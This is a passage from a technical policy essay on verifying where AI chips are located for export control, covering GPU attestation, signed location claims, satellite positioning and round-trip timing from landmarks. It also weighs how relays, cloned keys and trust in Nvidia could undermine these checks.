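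Physical tampering can also leave a report unchanged. The measurements cover firmware, configuration and certain fuses, so an attack that alters none of these produces no mismatch. According to Gu and colleagues, the threat model for Nvidia's protected mode excludes an attacker who opens the GPU's package and probes the wiring inside, on the grounds that such attacks are highly impractical. That assumption may be reasonable for a cloud operator who wants to read a customer's data, but a smuggler or a state that owns the GPU has more time and privacy, and can accept losing a few chips while learning how to attack the rest.

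The same threat model treats pulling a GPU out of its server as denial of service, because the customer loses access to the GPU but no secrets. In a location check, the verifier wants to detect when a GPU has been removed and shipped elsewhere. A valid report does not prove that the GPU is in a particular server. In Intel's architecture, the server that holds the GPU can be local or remote; only the GPU's driver has to run on the same machine as the GPU.

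An optional claim in version 3.0 comes closer by listing the physical data interfaces between a GPU and the NVSwitches, the chips that connect GPUs to one another. If the switches also attested, a verifier might be able to check that a GPU was still connected to the switches it left the factory with. This would make it harder to remove a single GPU unnoticed, but an owner could still move the whole rack without changing the connections.

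### How recent a fresh answer is

A nonce gives the verifier a simple test of freshness. Birkholz and colleagues express it as

time of checking − time of sending the nonce < permitted waiting time

A nonce must stay valid long enough for the verifier to issue a result, which may first require several responses from the revocation service and two manifests. Intel warns that the nonce may expire if Nvidia's service is slow, and recommends that client software be ready to retry.

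Suppose the verifier allows one minute for a reply. At 200 kilometres per millisecond, a signal could reach a point 6 million kilometres away and return in that time. The farthest point on Earth is about 20,000 kilometres away, a round trip of 200 milliseconds through an ideally straight fibre, so a longer limit rules out no location on Earth. To confine the chip to within 200 kilometres, the landmark must receive the reply within two milliseconds, 1/30,000 of the minute that would satisfy an ordinary freshness check.

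A new nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the measurements may be older. A device may measure its firmware when it starts, store the values and sign them three weeks later in response to a new nonce. If the device also reports the age of its measurements, a verifier that trusts the reported age can add it to the waiting time.

RFC 9334 describes two alternatives to nonces. In the first, a device with a trustworthy clock signs the time, although many trusted execution environments (the shielded parts of processors) have no such clock of their own. In the second, a central service sends out an identifier at regular intervals, and every device includes it in its reports. The verifier then doesn't have to track a nonce for each device, but devices can use the identifier throughout the interval, so the landmark has no starting time from which to measure a response.

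### Three reports that ought to fail

The verifier sends a new nonce with each request, so it can detect a report recorded before the chip went abroad. That report contains an old nonce, and replacing it with the new one would invalidate the signature.

The nonce check shows that a report is fresh only if the relying party, or somebody it trusts, chose the nonce. In one mode that Intel describes, the client software that collects the GPU's evidence also generates the nonce. Nvidia's claim that the nonces match then shows only that the report agrees with the number submitted alongside it. An old report submitted with its original nonce would pass too, and Nvidia lists no claim that the nonce is new. A regulator therefore has to compare the nonce in the token with the one it sent. This also protects it against an old token, which still has a valid signature from Nvidia.

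**A genuine report can come from old firmware with a known flaw.** The nonce is fresh, the signature is good and the report describes the firmware accurately. The verifier chooses the manifests by the version numbers in the report, so it compares the old firmware's measurements with the approved values for that version, and they match. The comparison detects altered firmware but doesn't show whether the firmware is outdated.

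The report passes unless one of two other checks catches the problem. Nvidia can revoke the certificate behind the old manifest, which makes the manifest fail. The relying party can also set its own minimum versions, since the token includes the version numbers.

Old versions can stay on the list for some time. A page on the IETF wiki reproduces part of Nvidia's public catalogue of manifests as of April 2025. The catalogue still included driver version 535.104.05 for the Hopper generation, although Nvidia's claims documentation was using a version from the later 550 series as an example. A regulator therefore cannot assume that a version in the catalogue is current. The entry does not establish that the old driver had a dangerous flaw, or that its manifest would have passed the revocation check. The manifest certificates in Intel's sample expire in late 2027, which could eventually exclude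 those versions, but the expiry date was set in advance and does not depend on when somebody finds a flaw.

Nvidia can also change what passes without changing the chips. Until December 2024, NRAS accepted manifests for pre-release drivers, whose certificates Nvidia marks as "on hold". Since then, Nvidia has rejected them unless the client asks to allow them. A regulator would need to know which setting produced a result, particularly if the owner submitted the request.

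Suppose the server in Singapore forwards the nonce to a working GPU in another country and returns that GPU's genuine report as its own. The nonce matches, Nvidia's certificates are valid, the firmware is current and the overall result is "true". Whether any other check detects the substitution depends on which GPU produced the report.

If the owner used a different GPU from the one being examined, the report will contain the wrong device identifier. The verifier can't learn which identifier to expect from the manufacturer's endorsement, so this check needs the record of device keys made before shipment. Birkholz and colleagues likewise suggest that a verifier can store the keys of particular devices instead of trusting everything the manufacturer has certified.

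If the right GPU answers from the wrong country, the report contains the correct identifier and no sign of the problem, which can be detected only from the response time.

Intel offers a combined attestation of a server's main processor and a GPU. Intel's service checks the processor and Nvidia's checks the GPU, so two valid results do not in themselves show that both are in one machine. The draft *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) defines a common format for such combined results, but the format does not establish where the two parts are.

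### When the maker is also the verifier

Nvidia certifies its GPUs, publishes the reference values, answers revocation enquiries and runs NRAS. It also writes the firmware that the GPU measures. RFC 9334 allows one organisation to hold several roles, but leaves it to the designers of each system to check that their security assumptions still hold when roles are combined.

A relying party can do some of this checking itself. Nvidia's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends the company's own cloud service, NRAS. That is sensible advice for a cloud customer who already trusts Nvidia, because it moves the checking off a machine that may be compromised. A government that doubts Nvidia's independence would do better to run the verifier itself, though it would still depend on the company for the certificates and reference values. Intel offers a local verifier that replaces the call to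 NRAS, but it also needs Nvidia's manifests and revocation responses.

The difference is clearer if one imagines that Nvidia were dishonest, or that a court or government had compelled it to help deceive a regulator. The documentation contains no evidence that this has happened, but a treaty partner would have to consider the possibility.

Independent checking protects a relying party much better against a false verdict than against a false certificate. If NRAS issued a false result, another verifier could discover this by repeating the calculation on the GPU's original report, provided somebody had kept it. If Nvidia published a manifest for firmware that leaked keys, anyone who queried the catalogue might see the file, but they could not tell from its hashes what the firmware did. And if Nvidia certified a key that had never been inside a GPU, a second verifier would accept the certificate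 just as NRAS had.

Nvidia runs NRAS in a protected cloud environment that can itself attest to what it is running. This follows an approach that Birkholz and colleagues describe, in which the relying party first checks an attestation from the verifier. This check could reassure a regulator that nobody had altered the verification software, if the regulator knew what the software should be. It would not show that the manifests and certificates given to that software were accurate.

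How much the need to trust Nvidia matters depends on the relying party. The US Commerce Department can investigate Nvidia and punish it for false statements, so it may be content to trust the company, which has more to lose from fraud than from reporting an awkward result. A Chinese regulator that accepted the same token would be relying on an American company subject to US government orders.

Dependence on Nvidia also affects whether a result arrives. If NRAS times out, Intel's combined service returns an error instead of a token. NVIDIA (2025) provides the free research and development version of its attestation services "AS-IS" and without enterprise support. A data centre with no outside connection can't query the revocation service during the check. A regulator should therefore not treat a missing token as evidence that a chip has moved. If the landmark has kept the signed answer and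 its arrival time, it can complete the other checks when the service returns, and the delay won't change the distance limit.

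## Signed records of time and place

Nvidia's attestation report contains no location. The chip could add its coordinates and the time to the report and sign them with everything else, but it cannot detect where it is. It would have to get the coordinates from another source, and it would sign them whether or not they were correct.

A signature can establish that a statement is authentic, meaning that it comes from its supposed source and nobody has changed it since, but not that it is true. *Verifiable Proof of Environment Attestation Profile* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026) warns that a TPM will seal whatever data a sensor provides, including spoofed data. This is a smaller problem for firmware, because the chip itself computes the hash from the code it is about to run. Place and time come from outside the chip, so the verifier needs to know who supplied the value and who could have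 falsified it.

### A location tag in a TPM

The simplest supplier is an administrator who types the location in. Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues (2015), in *Trusted Geolocation in the Cloud*, describe a working system of this kind, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology built with Intel and several security companies. Cloud software moves customers' work between servers automatically, and the system was meant to keep that work out of countries whose laws the customer wanted to avoid. It works as follows:

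1. An administrator writes a location tag into the part of the server's TPM that keeps its contents without power.
2. Each time the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) starts, the server adds the tag to one of the TPM's registers.
3. On request, the TPM signs the hashes of the firmware, the hypervisor and the tag, together with a nonce.
4. A separate server compares these hashes with the ones on record from the day the administrator set the machine up.

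In one demonstration on three Dell servers, the management software allowed virtual machines to move only between trusted servers tagged "USA" and "MD" (Maryland). It blocked other moves with an error message.

If someone unplugs a server in Maryland and reinstalls it abroad, the TPM still holds the same tag, the tag still matches the record, and the dashboard still shows "Yes" under geolocation validation. Bartock and colleagues suggest measuring each server frequently, such as every five minutes, but each check only compares the tag with an earlier copy of itself.

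The tag does protect against an intruder who alters it through the server's software, because the altered tag no longer matches. That may be enough for a company that knows where its buildings are and only wants to stop its software from sending work to the wrong one. But Bartock and colleagues go too far when they write that management tools can use the stored information to "confirm the location of the host", because an administrator writes the tag, and under export controls that administrator may work for the smuggler.

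### The location claim in attestation tokens

The IETF has since standardised a field for location. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, RFC 9711 (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025), defines a common format for signed attestation messages. A device that uses the location claim must give its latitude and longitude, and can add details such as altitude, accuracy and speed.

The position may be old, since a device can go for hours without contact with a satellite. The device can report when it obtained the position or, if it has no working clock, the position's age in seconds. Both fields are optional, so a valid token can combine a fresh nonce with a position of unknown age.

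RFC 9711 also does not specify how the device obtains its position. It defines a message format and does not require any particular level of security for a claim or for the device that makes it. The token can look the same whether the coordinates came from a receiver on the circuit board or from a file that the host can edit, so the recipient has to find out from the device's maker which source was used. A verifier may also copy the location into its own signed result unchanged, so its signature does not necessarily mean that it checked the location.

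### A valid report with a false position

A future AI chip might issue reports with a location field that the host's software fills in. The owner could register the chip in Singapore, move it to a city 4,000 kilometres away and leave the host set to Singapore's coordinates. The verifier would then send a nonce and receive a report that passes every check but gives the wrong location.

| Premise | In this example |
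|---|---|
| 1. The device key signed the answer | True |
| 2. The key exists in one chip only | True; nobody has copied it |
| 3. The chip is running the expected firmware | True; the approved firmware copies the host's coordinates into the report, as its designers intended |
| 4. The chip produced the answer after the challenge | True; the report contains the nonce |
| 5. The round-trip time limits the distance | Not used; nobody timed the answer |
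| 6. The landmark is honest and in its recorded place | Not used; no landmark took part |

The first four premises establish that this chip has just signed these coordinates. To conclude that the chip is in Singapore, the verifier would also have to assume that the host supplied the right coordinates, and nothing in the report supports that assumption. Better protection for the key or the firmware would not help, because both worked properly.

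If a landmark in Singapore had timed the exchange, the answer would have taken at least 40 milliseconds to arrive. That delay would not have proved the location claim false, but the verifier would have seen that its only evidence for Singapore was the owner's word.

### Satellite positions

A satellite receiver connected directly to the chip would keep the host's software from choosing the coordinates. Each navigation satellite broadcasts its orbit and the time, and the receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Civilian signals are unauthenticated by default, as Krishnan and colleagues point out, so the cheap forging equipment that IAPS describes can work. An attacker needs access to the antenna, which a chip's owner already has, and can then get the chip's genuine signature on a position of their choice.

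Richardson (2026), in *Geographic Attestation Results*, notes the same problem with reception in data centres as IAPS. An antenna on the roof would solve it, but the receiver would then calculate the antenna's position rather than the chip's, because the cable delays every signal equally and the receiver treats that delay as an error in its own clock. The verifier must therefore assume that the antenna is on the building that houses the chip and that the owner has connected nothing else to the cable.

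Europe's Galileo satellites offer a partial remedy, Open Service Navigation Message Authentication, which lets a receiver check cryptographically that the satellites' messages are genuine. Krishnan and colleagues call it the strongest countermeasure available to civilians. It prevents a forger from inventing orbits or times. However, the check covers only the messages' contents, while the receiver works out its position from when they arrive. Genuine signals relayed from an antenna in Singapore would still pass. The relay adds the same delay to all of them, which again resembles a clock error, so only a receiver with an accurate clock of its own could recognise it.

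Krishnan and colleagues also recommend comparing several satellite systems, which makes forgery harder, and rejecting positions that jump suddenly or imply an impossible speed. The test for jumps depends on an accurate starting position, so it would not detect an owner who falsified the position from the first day.

### Clocks and signed time

A host can supply a false time as easily as a false place. In the format that Krishnan and colleagues propose, the machine sets the timestamp when it assembles its report, and the verifier rejects a timestamp too far from its own time. This catches a badly set clock, but it doesn't stop an owner from keeping the clock accurate and reporting a false location.

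The verifier hardly needs a signed time during a live check, because the nonce and the verifier's own clock already show when the signature was made. Signed times are more useful for records that a machine makes while no verifier is connected to it.

A clock on the chip is harder for the host to alter, but somebody has to set it, and it drifts. A typical quartz crystal error of 20 parts per million amounts to 1.7 seconds a day, which is accurate enough to date a log entry but not to measure distance. Suppose a landmark subtracted the time it sent a challenge from the time the chip claimed to receive it. The challenge takes 20 milliseconds to reach a chip 4,000 kilometres away. If the chip's clock is 19 milliseconds slow, the journey appears to take one millisecond, which puts the chip within 200 kilometres. Landmarks avoid this error by using their own clock to time both when they send the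 challenge and when the reply arrives.

The chip could instead send a random number to an outside time server, which signs and returns that number with the current time. If the chip counts 40 milliseconds between sending the request and receiving the reply, the correct time on arrival is between zero and 40 milliseconds later than the time in the reply. An owner who delays the reply widens this range, but cannot make the chip accept an earlier reply as new. The chip can then sign a reliable time, but it can do this in any country, so the signed time does not show where the chip is.

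Some records of time can still support a claim about place. RFC 9711 defines fields for the number of seconds since a device last started, the number of times it has started, and a value that differs from one start to the next. Moving a server to another country normally means unplugging it. If a landmark places a chip within 200 kilometres of Singapore on Monday, and on Friday the chip reports that it has run for four more days without restarting, it has probably not been moved far. The owner could have moved it under battery power, though that would be awkward for a large server. The inference also depends on premise 3, because the firmware must report these values accurately. A restart for maintenance produces the same record as a restart after shipping, so it makes sense to repeat the timed check after any restart.

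### Two drafts on verifiable location

The proposals by Krishnan and colleagues and by Richardson are individual drafts submitted to the IETF, so they are works in progress and have no standing as standards. Krishnan and colleagues' version of 13 June 2026 expires on 15 December. Richardson's version of March 2026 had an expiry date of 3 September.

Krishnan and colleagues' draft describes the evidence that a machine sends to a verifier. The machine's TPM signs one hash that covers its own key, the location data, the nonce, the time and the measurement of the software that gathered them. This prevents anyone from attaching the location from one report to another. In the abstract, they call the result a "single unforgeable statement". That is a fair description of its authenticity, but they later tell implementers not to rely on the TPM alone as evidence that the location is correct.

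Krishnan and colleagues combine sources of location evidence that an attacker would have to falsify separately. Their lowest level of trust requires only a single unauthenticated satellite fix. The highest requires authenticated satellite signals, anomaly checks and a signed statement from a mobile operator about where its network detected the device. They concede that a compromised or coerced operator can sign a false statement, which is a serious weakness if the government that controls the operator wants the chips.

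In the June version, the operator signs only the location data, which for plain coordinates means latitude, longitude and accuracy. It does not sign the nonce or a date, so a statement from January could apparently be reused in a report from June under a fresh TPM signature. The format also links the TPM to the modem by hashing their identifiers together. This records that the two parts belong together, but an owner could still leave the modem in Singapore and ship the rest of the machine elsewhere. The draft relies on hardware inventories or similar outside records to establish the sensor's integrity.

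An optional feature lets a machine prove that its coordinates lie inside an approved area without revealing them, but false coordinates inside that area would also produce a valid proof. Krishnan and colleagues recommend disclosing the coordinates for data centres, whose addresses are rarely secret.

The draft mentions response timing as a possible source of location data but leaves the details, including defences against relays, to later documents. So it does not yet specify the part of a location check that premises 5 and 6 describe.

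Richardson covers the next step, in which the verifier reports its conclusion to a regulator or customer. The verifier can name a country, state or city, or give the exact cabinet and rack position. It can also state that the machine is near another one whose location the recipient knows, although each verifier decides what counts as near. Richardson leaves it to the verifier to judge whether the evidence is good enough, so a reported location is no more reliable than the method behind it. Neither draft specifies who decides which coordinates belong to which legal jurisdiction.

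Richardson also allows for a human auditor, who looks at the machine and signs a statement of where it is. Such a statement might remain valid for months. The March version does not yet give the procedure, and the appendix reserved for it contains only placeholder text.

### Evidence of place and records of assertions

A stamp adds evidence of place to the extent that its value comes from something the owner does not control.

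| Stamp | Who could falsify it | Value as evidence of place |
|---|---|---|
| Location tag in a TPM | The administrator, or anyone who moves the server | None beyond the administrator's word |
| Location claim filled in by the host | The owner | None beyond the owner's word |
| Ordinary satellite fix | Anyone with access to the antenna and cheap equipment | Weak |
| Authenticated satellite fix | Someone able to relay genuine signals | Moderate |
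| Mobile operator's statement | The operator, a government that controls it, or an owner who separates the modem from the chip | Moderate, if it has a date |
| Auditor's statement | The auditor, or someone who deceives the auditor | Strong on the day of the visit, if the auditor also obtains a signature from the chip |
| Signed time | The owner, if the host supplies it | None by itself |

A signed location claim can help an investigator even when it is not evidence of where the chip is. Krishnan and colleagues suggest logging successive reports with chained hashes, as a TPM does with its measurements, so that each log value depends on all the earlier reports. The verifier computes each nonce from a secret and the previous log value. Anyone with a trusted copy of the latest log value can detect a missing or altered report. If inspectors later found that a server reported to be in Singapore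 was in another country, they would have a dated series of false statements that the owner could not alter without detection.

The chip's signature identifies only the chip, so the owner could still blame false coordinates on a configuration error or an intruder. A regulator that wants to hold the company responsible should also require it to sign the declaration with its own key. An established data-centre operator that lied would then risk prosecution and the loss of future supplies, but a shell company set up for one shipment may no longer exist by the time inspectors arrive.

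## Turning response time into a limit on distance

A landmark can limit where a chip could be without relying on anyone's claim about the chip's position, because no signal travels faster than light. This requires a clock at the landmark, a correct record of the landmark's position and an assumed maximum signal speed.

### From a response time to a circle

Let T be the round-trip time, d the distance between the landmark and the chip, and v the signal's speed. The signal has to go out and come back, so it covers at least 2d and needs at least 2d/v to do it. Everything else that happens during the exchange, such as a detour, a queue in a router or the chip's own computation, takes some additional time and never a negative amount. So

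T ≥ 2d/v, and therefore d ≤ ½ × T × v

At fibre speed, about 200 kilometres per millisecond, the radius is 100 kilometres for each millisecond of the round trip.

The signal may take different routes out and back. In a technical proposal that follows up its 2024 report, IAPS estimates the one-way delay as half the round-trip time, and notes that this assumes equal speeds in both directions. The upper limit on distance holds without that assumption, because the signal covers at least 2d in total however the delay divides between the two directions.

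Since the other delays only add time, the fastest of several replies gives the tightest valid limit. The IAPS proposal has each landmark measure the response time repeatedly, typically 20 times in a row, and keep the minimum.

IAPS's 2024 report illustrates the calculation with a landmark in Osaka. The average one-way time from a data centre in Tokyo is 4.665 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 933 kilometres of the landmark. Tokyo is about 400 kilometres from Osaka, but the larger circle still excludes China, which is enough for the check. From Shanghai, the average is 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a radius of 4,848 kilometres. That circle contains both Shanghai and Tokyo, so a response this slow could come from a smuggled chip or from one in Japan with a poor connection.

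Poor connections are common. A packet that IAPS traced from Moscow to New York went through Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 kilometres instead of about 7,500. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. IAPS therefore suggests a fixed cut-off for response time. If a reply takes longer, the verifier concludes only that the chip might be in a restricted country.

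### Faster signals and better routes

The limit holds only if v is the highest speed available to the chip's owner, and glass fibre is not the fastest medium. Radio signals, laser signals between satellites, and light in hollow-core fibre, which is filled with gas instead of glass, all travel at close to 300 kilometres per millisecond. A strict limit therefore has to allow 150 kilometres for each millisecond of the round trip. In the Osaka example, this increases the radius of the Tokyo chip's circle from 933 kilometres to about 1,400, just enough to include Shanghai.

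After some experiments with real response times, IAPS estimated that the stricter calculation might fail to clear correctly placed chips in more than half of cases. To exploit the difference in speed, an owner would have to build a radio or laser link over most of the distance, and would lose some of the time gained in switching between fibre and that link at each end. The fibre speed is probably a reasonable assumption for a smuggler, but the higher speed is needed for a treaty partner with its own satellites.

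IAPS worries more about dark fibre, which is installed cable that carries no traffic until somebody leases it. Whether it defeats a location check depends on how the verifier converts time into distance. Light travels no faster in dark fibre than in other glass fibre, so a signal still can't exceed the limit of 100 kilometres per millisecond, but a private line avoids the detours and queues of the public internet.

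Many methods estimate distance from typical internet delays instead of the physical limit, which gives smaller and more useful areas. In the follow-up proposal, the landmarks ping one another over known distances and fit a curve that lies above about 95% of the results. The verifier treats the curve as the farthest a chip could be for a given delay. Suppose the curve allows 60 kilometres per millisecond. A chip 1,000 kilometres away on a straight private line could answer in ten milliseconds, and the verifier would wrongly conclude that it was within 600 kilometres. Even without an attacker, about one measurement in twenty lies above such a curve.

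IAPS roughly estimates that one strand of dark fibre costs $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, so a 2,600-kilometre line would cost about $160,000 to $2.4 million a month. The operators of a scheme as large as the one alleged in the Super Micro case could afford that.

Added delay can also mislead a method that estimates positions. IAPS cites a 2010 study by Gill and colleagues in which attackers slowed some of a machine's replies and so moved its apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometres, with a 74% chance of avoiding detection. This works when the verifier takes a slow reply to mean that the machine is far from one landmark and so probably nearer another. If the verifier uses response time only to set an upper limit on distance, extra delay makes the circles larger and can't produce a false pass.

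So a verifier has to choose between a small area that is reliable under normal network conditions and a larger one that is reliable even when the owner controls the network. The larger area is better suited to IAPS's narrower aim of confirming that a chip is not in a restricted country than to general tracking.

### The time the chip spends signing

If the clock runs until the signed answer arrives, the round-trip time includes the time the chip takes to sign. A verifier that ignores signing time still gets a valid limit, but a loose one. Ten milliseconds of signing would add 1,000 kilometres to the radius.

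The alternative is to subtract an allowance, a, for the signing time:

d ≤ ½ × (T − a) × v

This is safe only if the chip can never sign in less than a, so the allowance has to be the fastest time an owner could achieve, not the typical one. Suppose a chip takes 10 to 13 milliseconds to sign and the verifier subtracts 10. If an honest owner's chip takes 13 milliseconds, the circle's radius is 300 kilometres too large. If an owner finds a way to sign in six milliseconds, the chip can be 400 kilometres farther away than the verifier calculates.

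Producing a full attestation report involves other steps besides signing, and the time they take may vary with the machine's workload. IAPS's basic formula has no term for this time, and its Osaka figures come from pings between data centres rather than from signed GPU reports. Setting an allowance would first require measuring report times on each GPU model, including on GPUs that someone had deliberately tried to speed up.

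Each run of the fingerprinting method that Tee and Happel propose takes about 2.9 seconds. An owner who made the computation 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 kilometres.

### Timing first and signing afterwards

Stefan Brands and David Chaum showed in *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (1993) how to keep the slow cryptography out of the timed exchange. The landmark times a reply so simple that it takes almost no computation, and the chip signs a record of the exchange afterwards. Adapted to an AI chip, the protocol works as follows:

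1. The chip chooses a series of secret random bits, say 32 of them. It sends the landmark a commitment, such as a hash of those bits together with some extra random data, which fixes its choice without revealing it.
2. The landmark sends one random bit and starts its clock. The chip compares this with its first secret bit and immediately returns 0 if the two are the same or 1 if they differ.
3. The landmark stops the clock, and they repeat the exchange for each remaining bit.
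4. With the timing over, the chip reveals its secret bits and signs the whole record of challenges and replies.

The verifier checks that the replies were quick enough and match the revealed bits, that those bits match the commitment, and that the signature is valid. The time taken to sign does not affect the radius, even if it is a full second.

Each step prevents a particular fraud. A relay machine in Singapore doesn't have the secret bits of a chip in another country, so to answer in time it has to guess each reply, with an even chance of being right. Its chance of guessing all 32 correctly is about one in 4.3 billion. It could instead collect replies in advance by sending the chip guessed challenges, but the chip would then sign a record containing those guesses, and the record would match the landmark's real challenges only if every guess was right.

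Without the commitment, a distant chip could itself cheat by sending random replies before the challenges reached it, then inventing secret bits to fit.

Single-bit challenges are useful over a few metres, where even the time needed to transmit a longer message matters. They would be awkward over the internet. A relay has an even chance of guessing each reply, so the landmark can't just keep the fastest of 32. Nearly all of them have to arrive on time, and one congested router could spoil the test. Internet delays are measured in milliseconds, so the landmark could instead send a 128-bit challenge in one packet and have the chip combine it with 128 secret bits. Nobody could realistically guess that reply, so the landmark could repeat the exchange with new secret bits and keep the fastest result.

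The limit on distance depends on the chip keeping its secret bits from the host until the timing is over. If the chip sent them to software on a server in Singapore, that software could give the quick replies while the chip signed the record in another country, and every check would pass. The same protected part of the chip that holds the device key should therefore produce the timed reply.

Present designs make this difficult. The IAPS proposal says that most AI accelerators cannot communicate with the landmark themselves, so the server's CPU does it for them. It requires the CPU to relay only messages the accelerator has signed, never to generate them. But it describes the timing exchange as a series of pings over a secure connection, without specifying that the GPU must answer each one. If the CPU answers the pings, the landmark has measured the distance to the CPU, and the GPU that produced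 the signature could be anywhere. IAPS notes that newer products place the CPU and GPU together, which limits the distance between them. That helps only if the verifier can establish that the CPU it timed belongs to the GPU that signed.

### A relay and a cloned key in Singapore

Suppose an owner says that a chip is in a data centre in Singapore, ten kilometres from a landmark, but the chip is in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. The landmark accepts replies that take up to two milliseconds. It uses distance bounding, so the measured time excludes signing.

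A signal in fibre takes 0.1 milliseconds to make the round trip from the data centre. If routers and other equipment add 0.9 milliseconds, the round trip takes 1 millisecond in total. The owner can leave a machine in Singapore that either forwards the challenges to Shenzhen or holds a copy of the chip's device key.

| What answers the landmark | Round-trip time | Radius at fibre speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
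| Genuine chip in Singapore | 1 ms | 100 km | Pass |
| Relay to Shenzhen over perfectly straight fibre | 27 ms | 2,700 km | Fail |
| Relay to Shenzhen at the speed of light in a vacuum | 18.3 ms | 1,830 km | Fail |
| Machine in Singapore with a cloned key | 1 ms | 100 km | Pass |

The relay adds at least 26 milliseconds over fibre, and more over a real cable route. Even an ideal radio link would add more than 17 milliseconds. With a radio link, the fibre formula gives the wrong circle, since a radius of 1,830 kilometres leaves out Shenzhen. The chip still fails, because 18.3 milliseconds is far too slow for a chip in Singapore. The choice of signal speed therefore matters much less for testing whether a chip is in the same city as a landmark than for drawing an exact boundary around a distant chip.

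The landmark could also allow for ordinary network delays by accepting replies that take up to ten milliseconds, and it would still detect both relays. But if the signature fell inside the timed exchange and the verifier allowed an extra 30 milliseconds for it, the relay over fibre would pass.

No time limit would detect the cloned key, because the machine in Singapore can choose its own secret bits, commit to them, answer at once and sign the record without contacting Shenzhen. A more accurate clock or a denser network of landmarks would only show, correctly, that the holder of the key was nearby. The claim about the chip is false because premise 2 is false.

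The location claim is therefore only as reliable as the device key is secret. A relay fails the timing check for physical reasons, however much the owner spends, but Tee and Happel warn that someone with laboratory equipment and physical access to a chip might extract its key. If the verifier registers chips individually, the owner needs a separate key for every missing chip, so the cost of each extraction matters. Once the owner has the keys, though, one ordinary computer in Singapore could answer for a thousand chips.

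### What the published tests measured

The most detailed published results come from Alpay and Alpay, who tested rented GPUs without the providers' help. They used RIPE Atlas, a public network of volunteer-hosted measurement probes with registered positions.

In one run, a rented machine in Sofia measured its response times to 48 fixed stations around the world and got results from 30. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometres, which corresponds to a round trip of about 32 milliseconds. Alpay and Alpay then checked which cities on a list fell outside at least one circle. They report that 9 of 11 decoys were rejected, but one of the 11 was Sofia itself. The circles ruled out nine of the ten false locations, including New York, Mumbai and Tokyo, but not Reykjavik. To exclude Reykjavik, they used the Bulgarian registration of the machine's network, which is a record rather than a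 physical limit.

Besides producing large circles, this arrangement would let a dishonest provider alter the times, because the clock was on the rented machine, which the provider controls.

For a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GPUs, Alpay and Alpay reversed the direction and had the probes time the machine. They discarded the probe with the impossible reading, and the other 168 placed the machine within 44 kilometres of the data centre that the provider had named. All 11 decoys failed. The nearest probe received its reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which gives a circle with a radius of 79 kilometres. The overlap of several circles can be smaller than any one of them, which would explain the 44-kilometre figure. In a third run, 167 probes placed an older V100 within 270 kilometres of its declared site. The nearest useful probe gave a radius of 298 kilometres, so the two results differed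 mainly because of how close a probe happened to be.

**None of these times came from a GPU.** The B200's machine ignored ordinary pings, so the probes tried to connect to an open port, and the networking software at that address replied. The 44 kilometres therefore apply to whatever machine accepted the connection. A provider could have put a forwarding computer there and kept the GPU elsewhere. Alpay and Alpay argue that their fingerprint of the GPU rules this out, but the GPU did not compute that fingerprint during the timed exchange.

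The tests show that public equipment, most of it installed for other purposes, can locate a cooperative host to within tens of kilometres where probes are dense, which is useful evidence for premise 5. However, the decoys in the Sofia run were easy to rule out, and a smuggler is more likely to claim a neighbouring country than another continent.

Developers have also demonstrated the method with signed answers from Nvidia H100 chips, using landmarks running on Google's cloud service, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Avellar and Grunewald call the system a rudimentary prototype. Neither account gives response times or accuracy, so the demonstration is evidence that the parts can work together, but it doesn't show how small a circle they produce.

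Other published accuracy figures vary because they describe different things:

| Source | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Alpay and Alpay | 44 km for the B200, 270 km for the V100 | Distance from the declared site, from timings of the host |
| IAPS proposal | Median error under 100 km | An estimated position in Europe, with 80 landmarks |
| CAIS Action Fund | About 50 miles (80 km) | An advocacy group's description of the method |
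| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | About 20 miles (32 km) at best | A policy research centre's estimate, as reported in the press |

A median error of 100 kilometres means that half of the estimates were off by more than that. It does not establish how far an owner could move the result by interfering with the network. CAIS Action Fund does not cite a particular test for its figure in its public explanation of the bill.

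The CSET estimate comes from Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which took it from Tech Times, so its exact conditions are uncertain. By that account, the method cannot reliably distinguish data centres that are close together. Confining a chip to 32 kilometres with a single landmark would require a round trip of no more than 0.32 milliseconds, less than half the fastest time in the B200 test, so "at best" is an important qualification. Export controls may not require telling two data centres in Singapore apart, but enforcing a rule that licensed one particular building would require other evidence.

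### Where to put the landmarks

The accuracy a regulator needs depends on the distance to the nearest place where the chip should not be. In IAPS's scheme, a landmark's circle must not overlap any restricted country.

Sydney is more than 7,000 kilometres from China, so a landmark there can accept replies that take up to 70 milliseconds, assuming signals travel at fibre speed. A reply from a chip in Perth, about 3,300 kilometres from Sydney, takes at least 33 milliseconds. One landmark could therefore cover Australia, although a second would help if the first failed. Gdansk is only about 100 kilometres from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. A landmark in Gdansk would have to receive the reply within one millisecond, or within about 0.67 milliseconds if the verifier allowed for signals travelling at the speed of light in a vacuum. An ordinary data-centre connection might miss that limit even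 if the chip were in the same city.

IAPS therefore proposes a few landmarks each for Western Europe, Africa, Australia and the Americas, and roughly one per large city or subregion in East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia. For sites near a border, its later proposal adds authenticated satellite positioning. This would require an antenna and have the weaknesses of satellite evidence, but an owner would have to defeat two different systems at once.

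Response time depends on the kind of connection as well as the distance. IAPS advises against data centres that send traffic over a private backbone network, which can add delay, and prefers those connected directly to the internet providers that the chip owners use. In countries with less developed networks, a provider may send domestic traffic abroad and back, so even a landmark in the right city can receive slow replies.

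A scheme that only confirms that chips are in permitted countries needs no landmarks in restricted ones. This is a considerable advantage because it keeps the landmarks away from the security services with the most reason to interfere with them.

### Dishonest and misplaced landmarks

If a landmark reports too long a response time, its circle grows. An honest owner may then fail a check, but a smuggler gains nothing. The danger is a reported time that is too short, because the circle may then exclude the chip's true location.

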